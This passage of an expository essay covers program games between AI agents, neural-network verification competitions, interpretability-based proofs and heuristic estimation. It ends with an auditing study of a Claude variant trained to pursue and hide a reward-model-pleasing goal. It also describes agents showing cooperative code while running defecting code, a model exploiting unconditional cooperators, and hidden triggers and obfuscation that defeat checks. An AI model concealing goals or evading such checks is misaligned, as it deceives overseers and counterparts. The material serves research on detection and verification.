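Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then asked which type of agent would take over if successful types became more common. They used replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory. If xᵢ is the share of type i in the population, fᵢ is its average score against the current mix and f̄ is the average score of the whole population, then the share changes at the rate

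dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

A type that scores above average therefore becomes more common. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on where it started. The researchers suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write, while a good Coin Game program has to handle movement and timing.

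They describe the results as approximate program equilibria. That is generous, because in a program equilibrium no player can earn more by switching to another program, and this calculation compares only three sets of instructions given to one model. A fourth set, or a stronger model, might do better than all three.

### Newer models and other games

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, independently had language models rewrite programs in response to an opponent's code, with feedback from game scores and automatic tests. The method worked in several coordination games and in Level-Based Foraging, where agents gather food together on a grid. The players in these games largely want the same outcome, so the results are better evidence that models can coordinate through code than that they can tell whom to trust.

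The games in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) can have many more players. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies for the paper as Python programs, but the programs see only the history of the game and can't read each other.

Glass had players submit strategies in plain English instead of code. In each match, one player either splits a sum of money equally or takes it all, and a language model makes that decision by applying the player's strategy to the text of the other player's strategy. Nine strategies gave 81 matches, which Claude Opus 4.6 decided first. When two newer models decided the same matches, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. The disagreements all concerned borderline judgements, such as whether a strategy was too generous to players who take from others. Claude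 Fable 5's safety filters blocked eight matches by mistake, so another model decided those.

The most successful strategy, also called Mirror, shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When two copies meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their texts, just as there are two coherent outcomes when two decision trees each cooperate if the other does. All three models chose sharing. Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned that a reciprocal strategy is cooperative by nature. Löb's theorem determines the outcome between two FairBots, but here the outcome depends on how the model interprets the author's intentions. To predict it, a strategy's author would have to know which model will read the strategy, and Glass's results cover only texts not written to manipulate the reader.

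Understanding an opponent can also lead a model to exploit it. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) followed a model's beliefs sentence by sentence as it reasoned during a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where it had to infer its opponent's type from the opponent's moves. In one game, the probability that the model would defect rose sharply once it was sure that its opponent always cooperated. Anyone who writes a cooperative program therefore needs to make it clear that the program also punishes defection.

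Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner left formal verification for later work, and other researchers have since begun it. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes an AI system that takes strategies written in ordinary language and produces proofs of what happens when they play each other. The proof checker Lean then verifies the proofs. Without help, the system reproved 40 of the 45 results for pairings of nine programs.

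Duclaux and colleagues also used Lean, and proved that when a bounded FairBot plays CUPOD, the agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, and both have the same proof limit, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, as Critch and colleagues had conjectured. In the paper's proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The swap also turns each agent into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

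### Is the program shown the program that runs?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran both programs in each of their games, so each program was certain to receive its opponent's actual code. Two companies whose agents deal with each other over the internet don't have this guarantee, because one company could show the other a program that cooperates and run one that defects.

Duclaux and colleagues model programs that receive some information about their opponent's program, but not necessarily its full text. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent and makes any move the player wants. Replacing a cooperating program with a defecting one then gains points, because the opponent's move depends only on the information it receives. They prove that under this condition, the pure program equilibria, in which no player picks a program at random, produce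 only the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves mutual defection. In their experiments, more cooperation could last when programs were more transparent.

An imperfect check can be enough to deter switching. Suppose it catches a switched program with probability c, in which case the opponent defects and the cheater gets 1 point. A cheater who isn't caught gets 5. Cheating then earns 5 − 4c points on average, which is less than the 3 points from honest cooperation whenever c is above one half. The check has to be much better when there is more to gain, and would need to catch about 98% of switches if successful cheating earned 100 points.

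The simplest safeguard is a host that both sides trust, which collects the programs, shows each one to the other side and runs them. Companies without such a host could use hardware attestation. A special processor computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that the machine's owner can't access. The other company checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has read. It then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the company it is dealing with. A fingerprint that a company just publishes is much weaker evidence, because it shows that the published text hasn't changed, but not that anyone is running it.

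A program can hide its owner's intentions even when it is exactly the one shown. If it only asks the owner's server for a move, reading it doesn't show what that move will be. A useful check therefore has to cover everything that can affect the decision, including any other code the program calls and any data its owner controls. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoided much of this problem by telling the models not to import outside code.

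If an agent is itself a language model, the check would have to cover its weights and prompt as well as the surrounding code. *Parametric Open Source Games* offers a theory of games in which players submit numerical parameters instead of programs, and each player's behaviour can depend on the other's parameters. In practice, attestation could establish which network an opponent is running, but the player would still have to predict what that network will do.

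## Proving what a neural network will do

Running an opponent's network shows a player what it does on one input. To learn how it behaves on a whole range of inputs, the player needs a proof that covers all of them.

Undecidability doesn't rule out proving what an ordinary neural network of fixed size will do. Such a network consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Melo and colleagues point out that because the network always stops, one could check all 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits. With five input numbers of 32 bits each, that would take 2¹⁶⁰ runs, or about 10⁴⁸, so a practical proof needs a method that takes less computation.

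### Networks that keep aircraft apart

Researchers have long tested verification methods on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes its 45 networks, which have 300 ReLU units each. Each network takes five inputs that give the state of the aircraft and produces five outputs, one for each possible turn advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest output. A desirable property might be that the network never advises "no conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

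In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties to check. Later researchers checked four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, a total of 186 questions. Answering one originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

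### Two units, four cases

A much smaller network shows how the proofs work. Suppose an agent's policy takes two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and has two ReLU units, a and b:

```
a = ReLU(x + y − 1)
b = ReLU(x − y)
s = 1.75 − a − b
```

The agent cooperates if s is above 0. To prove that it always cooperates, one can't try every x and y, but there are only four cases to consider, because each of the two units is either on (passing its total through unchanged) or off (returning 0).

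| Unit a | Unit b | Where this happens | s | Lowest s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | x + y ≤ 1 and x ≤ y | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Off | On | x + y ≤ 1 and x ≥ y | 1.75 − x + y | 0.75 |
| On | Off | x + y ≥ 1 and x ≤ y | 2.75 − x − y | 0.75 |
| On | On | x + y ≥ 1 and x ≥ y | 2.75 − 2x | 0.75 |

In each row, s is a linear expression and the conditions on x and y are linear inequalities. Finding the lowest value of s is then a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. Since s never falls below 0.75, the agent always cooperates.

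Every extra unit doubles the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, far too many for any computer to check one by one.

### Skipping most of the cases

Tools avoid checking most of the cases by using a method called branch and bound, which starts with a rough bound for all the cases together. In the small network, a and b are each at most 1, so s is at least −0.25. That isn't enough for a proof, so the tool splits the problem according to whether unit a is on or off. If a is off, s is at least 0.75 for any value of b, which settles two rows of the table at once. If a is on, the tool has to split again on b. It examines three final cases instead of four. The saving is much larger in a big network, because a bound that succeeds when the tool has not yet split on 250 of the units covers 2²⁵⁰ cases.

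Better bounds need fewer splits. The rough bound allowed a and b to be 1 at the same time, which is impossible, since a reaches 1 only when y is 1 and b only when y is 0. The leading tools keep track of such connections by bounding each unit with straight lines. The total x + y − 1 always lies between −1 and 1, and in that range a is never more than (x + y)/2. Likewise, b is never more than (x − y + 1)/2. When the tool adds these together, y cancels out:

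a + b ≤ x + ½ ≤ 1.5

So s is at least 0.25, and the proof needs no splits at all.

The tool also never has to split on a unit that is certain to be on, or certain to be off, for every input being considered. A narrow range of inputs leaves few units to split on, so proofs about small regions are much easier than proofs about every input the network could receive.

### A proof without an explanation

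These methods work even when nobody understands the weights. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) compares two networks, each with two inputs and three ReLU units. In one, every weight is 0, 1 or −1, and a line of algebra shows that the network returns the larger input. The other has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03, and Bollig remarks that its function is less clear. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. A reader might guess that it also returns the larger input, with a small error.

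We can test this guess case by case. If both inputs are between 0 and 10, one unit is always on, and the other two can each be on or off, which gives four cases. In two of these, which cover about 96% of the possible inputs, the output is within 0.07 of the larger input. But if the second input is less than about 9% of the first, another unit switches off and the error can reach 0.85. For example, the network returns 10.853 for the inputs 10 and 0. None of Bollig's three examples falls in that region.

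Opacity therefore doesn't rule out a proof, as long as somebody can state precisely what to prove. That is easy for "returns the larger input" or "cooperates on every x and y", and harder for "deals honestly with suppliers".

### The hardest networks

Branch and bound can still fail badly. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one set of linear conditions and produces an output that satisfies another. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) corrects mistakes in both halves of their proof.

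A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Katz and colleagues used an input to the network as the solution, but they did not show that a suitable input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of units that are on and off, which takes one bit per unit and can be checked by solving one linear program. The problem can therefore also be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is capped. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they extended the proof to every piecewise linear activation function.

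The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The proof turns a formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. But a network also accepts inputs like 0.3, so the construction needs a part that detects them. The original detector let through some values that it should have caught. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

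ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. For x = 0.3, it gives −0.3. They also proved that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

The competition includes 100 networks built from random formulas in much this way, with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them in 2026. An NP-complete problem can have many easy cases, and 100 variables is a small number for programs that solve logical formulas.

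### What the tools can prove

The 2025 competition, VNN-COMP, had 16 regular sets of questions, which at least half the participants had voted to include, and 9 extended sets. Whoever proposes a set chooses the time limit for each question, and the rules allow six hours for the whole set. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so guessing raises its expected score only if the chance of error is below 1 in 16. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 2,575 of the 2,699 regular questions, or 95%. That percentage slightly overstates the field's progress, because 1,080 of the questions were about networks with only 4,000 parameters.

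Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a larger contest with 24 regular and 6 extended sets. α,β-CROWN won again, answering 3,164 of 3,373 regular questions, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Here are some of α,β-CROWN's results in 2026:

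| What the network does | Parameters | Questions | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Detects malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 100% |
| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Sorts photos into 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Classifies larger photos (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Classifies small photos with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

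Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of VGG16, the largest network, with a time limit that averaged 20 minutes per property. Each property states that small changes to some or all of a photo's pixels can't change the network's answer. By contrast, all 36 answers about the traffic-sign networks were counterexamples, and no tool proved a network reliable in any of the nine remaining cases.

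The transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, did worst despite being tiny. A transformer multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, so its output isn't linear even after every unit's state is fixed. The designers had also removed the easiest questions and those where they could find a counterexample, so 61.5% understates what the tool can do with such networks. Another tool, ACT, certified all 200, but almost none of these questions have counterexamples, so the result can't show whether ACT certifies too readily. Elsewhere in the regular track, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

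Kimi K2, the language model that wrote programs for Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 14 million times as many as these small transformers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models. The questions would also be much broader, because a player wants to know how a model responds to every text an opponent might send, not just to small changes in one text.

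The chatbot questions apply this framework to language. Researchers reword a sentence in many ways that keep its meaning, and a language model converts each version into 30 numbers. Verification tools then check whether a small network correctly classifies every point in the smallest box that contains all the versions. In 662 of the 1,080 boxes, the best tools found a point that the network misclassified, though such a point may not correspond to any real sentence. Even a successful proof covers only the small network, not the language model that produced the numbers.

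### Authors who help and authors who hinder

Like the author of an eBPF program, the developer of a network can make it easier to check. Some training methods reward a network for properties that a tool can prove. In 2026 the competition used six image classifiers trained this way. One of them classified 83.5% of its test photos correctly, and for 66.0% of the photos α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was right and that no small change to the photo would alter it. The tool had 1,000 seconds for each photo and ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 photos tested across the six networks.

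An author can also make a network harder to check without changing its behaviour. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more units that a tool can't fix as on or off. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the problems in a set built with ReluSplitter, and in 2026 it solved all 120 in a different selection. As with CONTRARY, this doesn't help the author against a player who defects when the tool returns "unknown".

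A false certificate is more dangerous than no answer. In the 2025 verification competition, one set of questions contained only false properties, with counterexamples that standard searches rarely find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but NeuralSAT certified 12 of the properties and CORA certified 18. These tools are large programs, and the competition doesn't yet require them to produce proofs that a small checker could verify, though the organisers hope to require this eventually.

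Rounding causes a subtler problem. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore be wrong about a network whose output lies very close to the threshold. In the small example, a player could allow for rounding errors by asking for a proof that s is always above 0.001 rather than above 0.

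### Transformers that read texts of any length

An agent's policy may also have to read text of varying length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a whole text and accept or reject it, and ask whether any text makes a given transformer accept. If accepting means defecting, a proof that no such text exists guarantees cooperation with every opponent.

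The answer depends on how long the text can be and how precisely the transformer calculates.

| Length of text | Precision | Deciding whether some text is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Limited, with the limit written as tally marks | Any | NP-complete |
| Limited, with the limit written in binary | Any | NEXPTIME-complete |
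| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

For the first two rows, Sälzer and colleagues turn a tiling puzzle into a transformer. The input text lists tiles one after another, and the transformer accepts it if the tiles form a valid solution. Checking one proposed solution is easy, but solutions can be any size, and no algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether a solution exists. The obstacle is the same as in Gumbau Mezquita's argument about finite machines of every size.

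If the length of the text is limited, the problem is decidable, because one can in principle run the transformer on every text up to the limit, though this is slow. The problem's difficulty depends on how the limit is written, because complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the question. A limit of a million takes a million tally marks but only 20 binary digits. With tally marks, a text that the transformer accepts is no longer than the question, so a computer can check it quickly, and the problem is NP-complete. In binary, the text can be exponentially longer than the question, and the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. NEXPTIME-complete problems are proven to need more than polynomial time in the worst case, which nobody has proved for NP-complete problems.

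The last row is closest to real models, which store every number in a fixed number of bits. Such a transformer can distinguish only a limited number of positions in a text, so its information about position eventually repeats. This has much the same effect as limiting the text's length, and it makes the question decidable. But the question remains NEXPTIME-hard, and Sälzer and colleagues conclude that an automatic method that is both sound and complete is practically intractable. They add that existing tools for verifying transformers are incomplete, so the theorems don't apply to them directly. A tool that may answer "unknown" can still succeed in many cases, as α,β-CROWN did on 123 of the 200 photo questions.

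### A language model in a loop

A language model writes an answer in a loop, producing one token, adding it to the text and reading the result again. It stops when it produces a special end marker, but Melo and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees it ever will. Developers solve this by cutting the answer off after a fixed number of tokens.

The problem returns when the model works as an agent, because other software calls it repeatedly and it can keep notes and use tools between calls. Each call stops, but the whole process may run forever. Suppose the agent can write to a file of unlimited length and its instructions contain the table of a Turing machine. On each call, it reads one symbol from the file, looks up the matching entry in the table, writes a new symbol and moves one position left or right. If the model follows the table reliably, the loop can carry out any computation.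 Predicting whether an agent running Antihydra's table would ever finish would require solving an open problem in number theory.

The step limit that Melo and colleagues propose therefore has to cover the entire loop, not just each call. They also suggest allowing only about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to study each one. With a step limit and a fixed amount of storage, every question about the agent is decidable again.

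A decidable question can still take too much computation to answer. Suppose the agent's tools can return any of ten replies at each step. After k steps there are 10ᵏ possible histories, which would pass Melo and colleagues' suggested cap of 2⁸⁰ after 25 steps. Storage adds far more possibilities, since a one-megabyte file can have 2 to the power of 8 million different contents. Each check would also require running a large language model.

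In another part of VNN-COMP, small networks control physical systems in a loop, and a second network marks out a set of safe states. The tool has to prove that if the system is in a safe state now, it will still be in one after the next step. This one-step proof covers runs of any length, just as a set of situations that no step leads out of proves that a Turing machine never halts. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of these questions in 2025, proving six and refuting six.

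A state in those problems consists of two to six numbers, while the state of a language-model agent includes its whole conversation and every file it can change. Nobody knows how to describe the safe states of such an agent in a form that a tool could use, except for simple limits like the purchasing agent's $100 cap. To prove more than that about a large model, researchers would need a proof much shorter than the model's computation, and finding one would probably require understanding how the model works.

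## A small transformer whose workings are known

Researchers have used an explanation of how a model works to shorten a proof in this way, though only for very small models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on an easy task, worked out how the models do it, and used that explanation to write proofs about their accuracy. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network's weights produce its behaviour.

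### Picking the largest of four numbers

Each input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the model has to return the largest. There are 64⁴ such lists, or about 16.8 million. The model has 8,320 weights and a single attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. On average, 151 copies trained from different random starting points got 99.92% of the lists right.

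The attention head gives each of the four numbers a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. It combines information from the numbers in proportion to their shares, and the model returns whichever of the 64 possible answers scores highest.

To find out what the head had learned, the researchers multiplied its weight matrices together to get a table of scores. The model computes its answer at the last position, so the last number could affect every score, but neither it nor the order of the list has much effect. A number's score depends mainly on its size, rising by about 1.24 for each increase of 1. Shares grow exponentially with scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number one smaller. In the list 49, 49, 50, 49, the 50 gets 3.4 parts out of 6.4, or 53%. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their shares, so the model answers 50. The copying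 is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

### Fewer operations, weaker guarantees

Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

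The simplest program runs the model on all 16.8 million lists. This takes about 140 trillion operations, gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works. But it scales badly, because there are about 70 billion times as many lists of ten numbers as lists of four.

A much faster program checks only lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. Take the list 50, 12, 30, 7. The head only averages what it copies, so a mixture of 12 and 30 can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would on its own. If the model is right on simpler lists such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 30, 30, 7, it must also be right on the original. There are at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of three values. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, and lengthening the lists from four numbers to ten would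 make the proof only about six times as long.

Even shorter proofs consider two values at a time, relying on the head's strong preference for large numbers. A number 5 below the largest gets only about 1/480 as much attention as the largest, so the program can assume the worst about what the head copies from it without weakening the proof much.

| Proof | What it uses about the model | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
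|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | The head averages what it copies, and order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | Small numbers also get little attention | 2 million | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | One pattern also accounts for nearly all the scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention | The same, with a cruder check on what the pattern leaves out | 2 million | 31.6% | 2¹² |

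The last column is the researchers' measure of how much an explanation leaves out. It counts the numbers, or dimensions, still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully if the explanation is right. For brute force this is 2³⁰, one for each combination of a list and a possible answer. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Even the most detailed explanation in the table leaves about 4,000, roughly half the number of weights in the model.

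Some of the researchers' understanding of the model strengthened the guarantee without making the proof longer. Suppose a sum has two parts that both depend on y. When y is 0, both parts are 0, and when y is 10, they are 10 and −10, so the sum is always 0. A program that finds the worst case of each part separately gets 0 + (−10) = −10. If the researchers know that the second part depends mostly on y, they can move that dependence into the first part before looking for the worst case. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof takes about the same number of operations but guarantees only 34.9%, half as much.

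Shorter proofs usually gave weaker guarantees, but how much weaker depended on how well the explanation fitted the model. Proofs that treat the attention scores as a single pattern gave stronger guarantees for models in which that pattern was more dominant. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance explained about 41% of the variation in the guarantee between models. This evidence comes from one simple task, and people designed the proofs by hand.

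A guarantee about average accuracy also gives a player in a program game limited protection, because the author of a network that cooperates with 95% of all possible opponents may have chosen the 5% it doesn't cooperate with.

### Small errors that add up

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Each has one strong pattern and a small remainder that looks like noise. When the researchers multiplied the matrices out, the remainders had little effect. When they tried to avoid the multiplication by bounding each remainder separately, they had to allow for the worst possible combination of remainders. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

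For example, suppose that 10,000 units each contribute an error of 0.01 with a random sign. The total error will typically be about 1. Someone who doesn't know the signs has to allow for a total of 100, and finding the signs requires the computation that the proof was supposed to avoid. In a network with many layers, the worst case can grow again at each layer.

Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors, and they suspect that the errors' failure to build up often has no short explanation. The Alignment Research Center, which helped fund the work, goes further in its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It regards provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable, because it is hard to prove that something lacks structure. For example, the digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that each digit appears a tenth of the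 time.

### Other tasks, and a model designed for checking

Later work has applied the method to other small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of how such networks work, and neither led to a useful guarantee. The paper's new explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Turning an explanation into a proof therefore also tests the explanation, though the threefold speedup is tiny next to the factor of four million between brute force and the cubic proof.

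The transformers that pick the largest number have no ReLU units. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues extended the method to a layer of 512 such units in a network that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 59. They found that the layer approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one for each unit. They used this to prove that the relative error of the approximation is at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the part of the layer, where a bound of 1 or more would be useless. The actual error is 0.03 to 0.05. The researchers know that some of the rectangles' errors cancel out, but not how to prove this without a lot of computation.

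*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that such proofs still work only on small models, because the techniques are hard to scale. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, avoids this difficulty by changing the model's task. A small vision-language model does long arithmetic on an external sheet, much as a person does on paper. At each step it reads only three cells, then writes a digit, a carry or borrow, and the next operation. A column of an addition has only 200 possible cases, since each of the two digits has ten possible values and the carry is 0 or 1. Across all the operations there were 2,446 possible views, and the model handled every one correctly.

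Mohsenvand proved in Lean that a model which passes this check gives exact answers for numbers of any length. The check is brute force, but it is practical because the model is designed to have only a small view at each step, much as programmers write eBPF programs in a form the kernel can check. Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests is enough if the model can read its earlier steps too, as language models normally do.

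### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center wants to replace proofs with what it calls heuristic explanations. These are best guesses based on the assumption that a network's parts are unrelated unless somebody has pointed out a connection. The coin-toss estimate for Antihydra uses this kind of reasoning. For the transformers that pick the largest number, the Center's estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. It was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

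An estimate doesn't guarantee anything, so its quality needs some other test. The Center's test is to add up how many bits of surprise remain. For example, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates returns "true" on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output could have been either value, which makes 256 bits of surprise. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate returns "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the total falls to about 107 bits. Stating that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other takes 23 bits in all and leaves no surprise, because "X or not X" is always true.

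By this standard, researchers fully understand only tiny networks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* published a set of networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The Center more or less understands one with 32 weights fully, but not one with 432, which handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Its researchers could build a network by hand that does the task with 99% accuracy, but they can't explain the trained one well enough to estimate its accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling. Readers explained parts of the network in the comments on *AlgZoo* but had not produced such an estimate either. The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand, since the transformer that picks the largest of four numbers has 19 times as many weights as this network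 and its workings are known.

The Center has had more success with networks whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate a network's average output without running it, by carrying summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, from one layer to the next. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method in some cases matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations.

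The new method did even better on rare events. A tester who runs a network on N random inputs will probably never see something that happens once in 100N inputs. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the method sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30% with about as much computation as those N runs. This would help someone dealing with an agent that defects once in a million cases. But these random networks were untrained, and training creates patterns that these statistics miss. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Center says that its methods also break down as networks get deeper, and it offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones.

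The benefits for a trained network could be much larger if researchers found its structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers an event that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing the event once would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

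However, heuristic estimates are a poor defence against a hostile author. The estimate will miss a hidden trigger in a network unless someone has pointed it out. The Center doesn't require its estimator to check that an explanation is true, because it expects the explanation to come from an algorithm that follows the network's training. A player who accepts an explanation from its opponent can't count on that. A false explanation can make an estimate wrong, but it can't make a sound proof checker accept a false guarantee.

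### Measuring opacity

These experiments make it possible to measure opacity. An agent is opaque to an analyser to the extent that the most efficient known proof of the property in question takes more operations than the analyser can perform. Suppose an analyser can perform 2 million operations and wants to guarantee the accuracy of a transformer that picks the largest of four numbers. For each guarantee, the table uses the proof from the earlier table that takes the fewest operations.

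| Accuracy to guarantee | Cheapest proof | Cost compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 million operations | Affordable |
| 95% | 34 million operations | 16 times too much |
| 99.9% | 140 trillion operations | 67 million times too much |

The same network can thus be understood well enough for one purpose but not for another. A better explanation of how it works can change that, even if the network and the computer stay the same. Before Gross and colleagues worked out how the head chooses numbers, brute force was the only method available, and the 70% guarantee also required 67 million times too much computation.

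If a proof that takes little compute exists but nobody has found it, the problem is opacity, and more research could solve it. If no such proof exists, the problem is a compute limit, and no explanation will help. Structureless errors make it hard to tell which applies, because it is difficult to rule out a shorter proof.

A large language model that reads up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Nobody has published a way to prove a comparable guarantee about all of them that takes less computation than running the model on every one. Researchers who study such models therefore ask narrower questions, such as whether a model is pursuing a goal that its developers didn't intend.

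## Finding a hidden goal in a large language model

Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then asked four teams to identify the goal. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes this exercise, which it calls an auditing game. The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial chatbot model, so it was much more like the agents that companies now use than a transformer that picks the largest of four numbers is.

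*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how the model got its goal. The model was first trained on documents about an invented paper, supposedly from Oxford, on reward models. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters. The invented paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences without admitting it. To win, an auditor had to find the one motive behind these odd habits, which was to do whatever the model expected a reward model to score highly.

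*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden goal. With so few teams, this result would fit a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, even if every team had the same chance of success. The same people can't repeat the test, because they now know the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that earlier successes at this game depended on access to the training data. In their own experiments, an automated auditor that could search the first stage of that data often looked for "reward model" or a similar term and found the invented paper almost immediately. A company is unlikely to give an opponent the data it used to train its agent.

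Language-model agents can play the game many times from the same starting point. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools to inspect its internals. The agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If ten independent copies each had a 13% chance of winning, at least one would win about 75% of the time, but whoever pools the reports would still have to recognise the right one. The researchers used this game while developing the agent, so these rates may be too optimistic.

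### Translating activations

A network's weights stay fixed as it processes text, but each layer produces a new list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Most methods for looking inside a large model are meant to turn activations into something people can read.

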